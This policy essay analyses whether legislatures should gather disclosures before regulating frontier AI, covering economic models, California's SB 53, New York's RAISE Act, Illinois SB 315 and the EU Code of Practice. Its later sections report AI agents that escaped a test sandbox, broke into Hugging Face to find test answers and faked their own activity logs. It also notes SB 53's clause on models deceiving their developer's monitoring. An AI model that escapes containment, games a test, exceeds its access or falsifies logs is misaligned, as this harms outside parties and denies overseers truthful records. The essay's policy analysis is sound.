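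The planner in this model delays the technology, not binding rules on it, so these results do not clearly support learning before regulating. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore recommend taxing the new technology, or banning its use in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved relatively safe. Both are substantive rules, and if a government only collected disclosures, firms would still adopt too fast.

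Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their results with caution because nobody knows the right parameter values. Their model also concerns the spread of a technology through the economy, so it does not cover an AI system that is dangerous while only its developer is using it.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different recommendation from Acemoglu and Lensman by changing one assumption. Their planner learns simply because time passes, which Gans calls "lab learning". In his model, people learn about harms through use, so the more widely they adopt AI in the first period, the more likely any harm is to show up before the second.

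If society can later withdraw AI, learning through use is a reason to adopt it faster. Faster adoption can be worthwhile even when the planner expects a loss in the first period, because wide use shows whether AI is worth keeping. If society cannot withdraw it, the prospect of learning should make an optimistic planner more cautious. A pessimistic planner, who would otherwise reject AI altogether, may want to allow limited use to learn more.

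Fisher and Hanemann had made the same distinction in 1985. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the land. They believed that research could usually proceed without development.

AI developers can learn both by testing for dangerous capabilities before release and by studying reports of harm in use. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well when what is tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs, but poorly when harm depends on how people respond. Schools, for example, may discover only after years of use whether generative AI discourages pupils from studying. Gans's argument for faster adoption is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. He was mostly concerned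 with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he considered similar to harms from earlier waves of information technology.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*, which models a developer that may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the developer can scale up the technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as information arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the regulator the best guaranteed result across all the ways the developer might learn and all the degrees of risk-seeking they consider. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

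Intuitively, if a developer that likes risk decides to go slower than the cap, it must have a reason that a more cautious regulator would share. The regulator therefore needs to worry only about developers that want to go faster.

In hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They do not conclude that governments should already be slowing AI down, and the right cap might at first be too loose to affect anyone. But in their model the government has the authority to impose a cap from the start and learns while the cap is in place, whereas a legislature that begins with disclosure has to create that authority later.

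Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), raises a problem with relying on disclosure. Private laboratories are often best placed to learn about a technology's harms, but they often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it. A laboratory that expects its evidence to bring restrictions has little reason to report its beliefs truthfully.

All these models also assume a planner or regulator who acts on whatever she learns. They therefore leave out the main practical worry about starting with disclosure, which is that a legislature will receive an alarming report and do nothing.

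### A worked illustration

A small example can include that worry. The numbers are fictional, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose frontier AI has a 0.2 probability of posing a severe risk. If it does and the government never regulates, the harm is 60. A strict safety rule costs 10 and prevents all of the harm. Disclosure costs 1. If the government waits for disclosures before deciding whether to impose the rule, a harm of 10 still occurs in the severe case. Disclosures never raise false alarms, so a government that waits for them never imposes the rule on a harmless technology.

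| Policy | Cost if the risk is severe | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never rule | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| Learn first, and act on the danger | 21 | 1 | 5 |
| Learn first, but miss the danger or ignore it | 61 | 1 | 13 |

Learning first places by far the smallest burden on society of any policy when it works, because the government imposes the strict rule only when it needs one, but the largest when it fails, because society bears the burden of disclosure and still suffers the full harm.

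Let x be the chance that, if the risk is severe, disclosure reveals the danger and the government then acts on it. The expected cost of learning first is 1 + 0.2 × [20x + 60(1 − x)] = 13 − 8x. This is lower than the expected cost of never imposing binding rules if x is above 0.125, and lower than that of imposing them now if x is above 0.375.

That second threshold can be harder to meet than it looks, because x is the chance that disclosure reveals the danger and the government then acts. If each step has a 60 percent chance, x is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The expected loss from learning first is then 10.12, which makes ruling now slightly better. With the same chance of government action, learning first would be better only if disclosure had more than a 62.5 percent chance of revealing the danger.

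The assumption of no false alarms favours learning first. Dropping it puts numbers on the hammer objection. If the government had a 10 percent chance of wrongly imposing the rule on a harmless technology, the loss from learning first would increase by 0.8 and the threshold would rise to 0.475.

Faster harm makes a much bigger difference. Suppose 30 units of harm occur during the wait instead of 10. The expected cost of learning first becomes 13 − 4x, so x must exceed 0.75 for learning first to be the better choice. Two steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time would not be enough. If more than 35 units occur during the wait, ruling now is better even if disclosure is certain to reveal the danger and the government is certain to act.

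So far the example has treated the strict rule as permanent. Suppose instead that the government can impose it now, require disclosure at the same time, and repeal the rule after one period if the technology proves harmless. A rule that lasts one period costs 3. With perfect learning, imposing the rule first costs 5.4 in total: 1 for disclosure, 0.2 × 10 for the severe case, and 0.8 × 3 for the harmless one. Learning first costs 5 even when x is 1, its most favourable value, so it loses most of its advantage over imposing the rule now.

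Ruling first can be the better choice when learning is imperfect. Suppose the rule stays in force unless the government repeals it, and the chance that the government recognises a harmless technology and repeals the rule is also x. Ruling first then costs 11 − 5.6x. At x = 0.36 that is about 9, compared with 10.12 for learning first. Learning first costs less only when x exceeds about 0.83. A government that rules first and fails to learn keeps an unnecessary rule costing 10, whereas one that waits and fails to learn may suffer a harm of 60. This advantage of ruling first depends on the rule staying in place by default. If the rule expired automatically, the government would have to act to keep it, and a failure to act could again allow the harm.

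The case for learning first is strong only if disclosure is likely enough to lead to action, the harm builds slowly, and rules are considerably harder to remove than to add. The first and last conditions are hard to meet together. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, a figure Winter and Bullock cite in arguing against broad federal preemption of state AI laws. A Congress that passes so few laws would struggle to repeal a mistaken AI rule, which is a reason to wait before making one, but it would also struggle to pass a rule after the disclosures arrived.

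## What the disclosure laws make developers reveal

How much a legislature can learn from a disclosure law before it regulates depends on what developers must disclose, who receives it and what the recipient may do with it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to make some information public and to give some to a state agency in confidence. Two earlier proposals each relied mainly on one of these routes.

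### The Commerce Department and Anthropic proposals

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a rule requiring confidential reports under President Biden's executive order on AI. Every quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau if it planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations within the next six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about the training, the results of red-team tests, and the ownership and protection of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need them to run a copy of the model.

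The bureau would have known about a training run before it began, and none of the later state laws provides such advance notice. But the rule depended on the executive order. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the department abandoned the rule.

Anthropic's transparency framework, proposed in July 2025, would require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks and, with each new model, a system card summarising its tests and safeguards. Lying about compliance with the plan would be illegal. Anthropic suggested exempting companies below thresholds such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. It presented disclosure as an interim step while governments and companies worked out safety standards, and argued that policymakers could use the disclosures to judge whether further regulation was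 warranted. Anthropic already published both kinds of document, so the proposal would have required little extra work from it.

### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

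Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about new models, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. However, the civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident faces no fine under the law. A laboratory with billions from investors but no product to sell yet could count as a smaller developer. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

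Most of the disclosures concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
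- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already public in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The single-incident requirement also excludes harm that builds up gradually, such as job losses, so a legislature that relied only on SB 53 would learn nothing about such harm.

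### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics. It must explain how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it then takes, and how it uses outside evaluators. Other topics include protecting unreleased weights from theft and managing the risks of its internal use of its models, such as a model getting around oversight.

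The duty to follow the framework is the closest SB 53 comes to a substantive rule, because the attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework. But the company decides what the framework requires. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company could comply by stating that it does essentially nothing because it considers the risks unimportant.

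That reading fits the statute, which requires a company to describe only how it "approaches" each topic. A company can also abandon a commitment by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the penalty is for breaking a promise, a company takes on more legal risk the more it promises.

The second public document is a transparency report, which a frontier developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. All frontier developers must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It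 can put all this in a system card.

The duty to publish a report begins only when the company makes the model available to a third party, and sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing a report. The safety cases that Ball and Kokotajlo proposed would have covered that period.

Companies may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 does not require them to show the unredacted text to any state agency, and no agency has a specific duty to review the published documents.

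### Confidential reports to the Office of Emergency Services

The Office of Emergency Services coordinates California's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. Under SB 53 it also receives important information, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company, demand further documents or delay a release. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explainer, nevertheless says the law "suddenly makes" the office an important governing body for frontier AI.

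A large frontier developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule. They are the only information the state routinely receives about models before release. The duty covers only assessments the company has made, so a developer whose framework calls for few assessments will have little to send.

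The office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them under the California Public Records Act. SB 53 expressly allows the office and the attorney general to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries. A legislator deciding whether to regulate internal use might therefore never see the documents most relevant to the decision.

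Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A report to the office includes the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office is required to review only the developers' reports.

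The office may forward an incident report after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. SB 53 does not require the office to find out what went wrong. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that the state laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. A legislature may learn from a short description that an incident happened, but it will rarely learn enough to work out which rule would have prevented it.

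The office may also accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's if the federal one is at least as strict. The federal standard need not require developers to send reports to California, so the state could lose its main source of information about incidents.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident for the reporting duty:

1. **Tampering with or theft of weights.** Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates (copies out) a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
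2. **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. **Loss of control.** The developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception of the developer.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

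The first three clauses apply only after harm has occurred. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft is not reportable under the first clause. If an escaped model causes $100 million in damage but injures nobody, the third clause does not apply, and the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth clause can require a report before anyone is harmed. It applies only if the model deceives its developer, so openly switching off a monitoring system may not qualify. The developer must also judge whether the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and its own engineers may disagree. SB 53 therefore leaves out most of the near misses that Kolt and colleagues wanted companies to report.

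The whistleblower part of the law defines the same term slightly more broadly. There, unauthorised access to weights counts if it causes property damage, and the model does not have to be above the computing threshold. An employee's job may therefore involve incidents that the company has no duty to report.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

The whistleblower provisions protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop these employees from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report and must make it to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the problem.

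That list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services. An engineer outside the safety teams who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the whistleblower every month, and share reports with officers and directors each quarter, except that a report accusing a director does not go to that director. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. SB 53 uses the state's existing whistleblower hotline, not the expert one that Kokotajlo wanted.

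Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches of the disclosure duties. A large developer can be liable for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework or making a materially false or misleading statement. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that can be fined. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation that caused harm would have started at about $10 million.

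### The reports meant to inform later laws

Many analysts of SB 53 see it as the start of a longer process. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law's approach as starting with structured transparency and building "the evidence base needed for future regulation". John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the state laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 whose advisers included Dean Ball, says the law should not be the final chapter.

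SB 53 contains two main provisions for getting information back to lawmakers:

- **The incident report.** From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year to the governor and legislature on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The information must be anonymised and aggregated, and the office must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.
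- **The review of definitions.** By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

The attorney general must also produce a yearly anonymised report on whistleblower disclosures, again from 1 January 2027.

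These reports provide limited evidence for a safety rule. The incident report may contain very little in a year without serious harm, and if only one or two companies report incidents, it may be hard to include anything useful without identifying them. In its review, the Department of Technology can tell the legislature that the law covers the wrong companies. But it has no duty to recommend what the companies it covers should do about risk, or even to say whether the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow.

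SB 53 does not require the legislature to hold a hearing or vote on any of the reports, and lawmakers can act without them. In November 2026, more than a month before the first incident report could be due, Governor Newsom proposed adding safety standards and third-party oversight (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's main definitions, including all four kinds of critical safety incident.

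Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework and transparency-report duties identical, but the wording differs slightly. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. That could make it harder for a developer to satisfy the law with a nearly empty framework, though New York does not set a minimum level of safety either.

The more important differences concern who receives the reports. The RAISE Act creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services and charges large developers for its costs. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, compared with 15 days in California. The office may forward incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports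 Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that the office could share confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

The New York office can also consider adding reporting or publication requirements by regulation. For example, if the first incident reports contain too little detail, it could ask for more information after each incident without waiting for the legislature. From 2028, its yearly report must include any recommended updates to the act, which can concern any part of it. The act contains no whistleblower protections of its own.

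### Illinois and outside audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent yearly audits of frontier developers. New York had passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

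The audits begin in 2028. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, where it has departed from them, and how good its internal controls are. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

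An Illinois auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it promised in its framework. This makes the published information more trustworthy, since legislators don't have to rely only on the company's own account of its compliance. But the audit does not have to assess whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe, so a company that carefully follows a weak framework should pass.

Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. By 2029, its emergency management agency must start sending lawmakers yearly reports with any recommended updates to the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that some duties, including publishing a framework, start a year later. If the state accepts a federal reporting standard in place of its own, that standard must also require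 equivalent audits.

### The European Code of Practice

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier models should be regulated by having developers implement and publish safety frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, also uses frameworks, but developers send most of the detail to a regulator rather than publishing it. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding whether or not they sign.

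The Code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A signatory gives the European Commission's AI Office its full framework and a report on each model's risks and safeguards. It publishes summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Deadlines for incident reports range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, even if nobody is injured.

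| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits 2028 | Completed July 2025; voluntary |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations (presumption) |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
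| Safety framework | Published | Published, "in detail" | Published | Full version to AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Published by release | Published by release | Published by release | Full version to AI Office |
| Internal-use risk summaries | To emergency services office | To financial services office | To emergency management agency | No separate quarterly summary |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on harm |
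| Outside checks | Developer describes its approach | Developer describes its approach | Yearly compliance audit | Outside model evaluations, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Commitment not to retaliate |
| Maximum penalty for main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
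| Yearly report to lawmakers | From 2027 | From 2028 | By 2029 | None in the Code |

The AI Act also lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so an alarming report can lead to action under existing law. In the three American states, an official who receives the same report can pass it on, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the company has broken its disclosure duties or its own framework. If a company has complied with both but its model is still dangerous, these laws give officials no way to stop the model's release.

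## Whether the disclosures are good evidence

The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly make companies report on themselves. How much a legislator can learn from the reports therefore depends on whether a company with bad news has a reason to share it. In the 1980s, economists worked out the conditions under which a company has such a reason, and frontier AI fits those conditions badly.

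### Why silence can give bad news away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) study a seller who knows how good a product is. The seller can prove the product's quality or stay silent, but cannot lie. Both papers show that buyers will read silence as bad news, so almost every seller will disclose. Economists call this the unravelling result.

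Suppose AI companies have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and customers pay more for a safer model. If no company published its score, customers would assume the average, 50, and any company above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then know that the silent companies scored below 50 and would assume 25, so companies between 25 and 50 would publish too. Customers would next assume 12.5 for the rest, and so on until only the worst company had nothing to gain by publishing.

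The argument assumes that readers can check what a company publishes and know that it has the information it leaves out. It also assumes that publishing puts little burden on the company, and that readers punish silence, for example by buying from someone else. If frontier AI met these conditions, a legislature would need to do little more than ban lying, and could treat every gap in a safety report as an admission.

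The assumption about what readers know fails most clearly. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that unravelling stops when the company may have no information to disclose. In the example above, suppose customers think there is a 50 percent chance that a company has measured its score. A company with a bad result can then pass as one that never measured, and any company that knows its score is below about 41 does better by staying silent. Even if customers are 90 percent sure that a company has measured its score, companies that know theirs is below about 24 still do better by staying silent.

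Outsiders can't tell a developer that has found a dangerous capability from one that never tested for it. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, but this doesn't help a reader who wants to know about a test the framework never mentioned.

Outsiders also struggle to check what companies do publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban can be enforced only if someone notices that a statement is misleading.

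Publishing can also harm a company, because it may help competitors or invite lawsuits. If that harm equals a loss of 10 points in the example, every company scoring below 20 stays silent, even when customers know it has measured its score.

A developer also loses little by staying silent. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be its customers, and a customer who wants a good programming assistant may not care how thoroughly the company tested whether the model could help with biological weapons. A legislator may care a great deal, but the three state laws don't let any official hold back a model because its report lacks detail.

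SB 53 does repair part of this. A company must mark and justify its redactions, so readers at least know that it removed something.

### Vaguer promises and lower scores

Companies take on more legal risk when their statements are precise. Suppose a company intends to run a particular biological-weapons test before every release. If it promises that test in its framework and a team skips it once in a rush, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If it promises only to test appropriately, the same lapse is probably lawful. The company's lawyers will prefer the looser wording even if its engineers mean to run the test every time, and a legislator who reads the framework will learn less about what the engineers do.

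There is some evidence that AI companies have retreated from their safety promises, but it doesn't show why. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. Competition could explain this at least as well as legal risk could, and $1 million is a small sum to any of the four.

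The broadest measure of openness has also fallen. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), which covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happens once people use their models.

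The fall exaggerates the change somewhat, because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The third edition came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it mostly measures voluntary openness. A high score means only that a company published an answer, which may be inaccurate or worrying.

Even so, under unravelling, low scorers should feel pressure to catch up, and few seem to have felt it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

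### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public argument over whether a company had broken SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework (Fortune, 2026). Within a day the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not followed that framework and could owe millions of dollars.

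The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself whenever a model was rated high on cybersecurity. OpenAI maintained that it had complied, reading the framework as requiring these safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Dean Ball declined to take a side because he was advising a group writing about how to implement SB 53. He pointed out that OpenAI had published the same policy voluntarily for more than two years. The new law obliged the company to follow it, but created no trusted institution to settle what its ambiguous passages meant, so people argued about them online.

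Only the attorney general can enforce the framework duty, and his office does not appear to have announced any finding. A legislator could read the framework and OpenAI's report on the model and still not know whether the company had obeyed the law. The episode also gave other developers a reason to keep their frameworks ambiguous, because a clearer one would have weakened OpenAI's defence.

### The Hugging Face breach and SB 53

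A much more serious event followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with some of their usual safeguards switched off. AI agents running on these models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. They included agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, and on a more capable model that it kept for internal use.

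SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The one covering tampering with or theft of model weights requires death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so this clause did not apply, regardless of what the agents had reached.

The clause on catastrophic harm fit the breach better, since the law is meant to cover conduct such as an unsupervised cyberattack. But nothing suggests that the breach came near the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

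OpenAI seems to have lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but the clause on loss of control again requires death or bodily injury. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told legislators in August that "loss of control" had both technical and legal meanings, and would not say whether the company thought the breach qualified.

That leaves the clause on deceiving the developer, which does not require anyone to be hurt. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that the breach might meet one or more parts of this clause but that it was far less clear that it met them all:

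- **A frontier model.** Public information does not confirm that the internal model mainly responsible took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.
- **Deception aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring.** This part looks fairly strong. The outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI, so the exception probably does not apply. KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation overstates it.
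- **A materially increased catastrophic risk.** OpenAI could argue that stealing the answers to a test is a long way from killing 50 people. A critic could reply that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company is about as strong a warning as anyone will get.

A developer could have used this clause to justify either reporting the breach or not reporting it. When reporting depends on such a judgment, the more candid companies will file most of the reports and so look worse than their rivals.

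Late amendments narrowed the law by limiting some of its incident categories to events that actually result in harm, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### The August hearing

Two Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, said that the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had come to light through voluntary disclosure, not because of any reporting duty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked him whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", but he did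 not say whether any company had filed a report.

His answer shows how the office read the law, but he gave no reasons for that reading. Bauer-Kahan replied by listing thresholds, including 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage. Neither he nor Bauer-Kahan mentioned the deception clause, the one clause that might have covered the breach. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's briefing for the hearing, also left that clause out of its summary of the law.

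Snow also said OpenAI had detected similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the breach and had not managed to fix it in time. An official who had heard about the earlier behaviour could have asked OpenAI what it was doing about the problem before another company was harmed. SB 53 very probably did not require OpenAI to report that behaviour, since it had injured nobody.

The 15-day deadline would not have produced an early warning either. The 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests.

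Bauer-Kahan said that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the statute fairly, and the limit is sensible for ordinary hacking, but an attack on another company by an AI developer's own models is a different kind of incident.

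### What companies volunteered

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report after completing its review but had not given a date. OpenAI also brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in late August.

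Their report supplied much of the detail that legislators now have, but OpenAI limited what it could cover. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Legislators can learn from the report what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI acted reasonably on what it knew, which they would need to know to write a duty of care. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced his own investigation.

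Third-party evaluators have little protection if they find something a company wants to keep quiet. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators cut whistleblower protection for these evaluators from SB 53 at the last minute, and that a non-disclosure agreement can stop an evaluator from taking its concerns even to a regulator.

OpenAI's announcement led other companies to look for similar problems. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that her company had responded by reviewing about 141,000 of its test logs. It found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations because an outside partner had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. This is a little like unravelling, since one company's disclosure made it harder for another to stay silent.

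Anthropic's figures are also more useful than a bare list of incidents because they include the number of logs searched. Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000. A legislator could compare that rate with next year's, or with a competitor's if both companies searched equally well.

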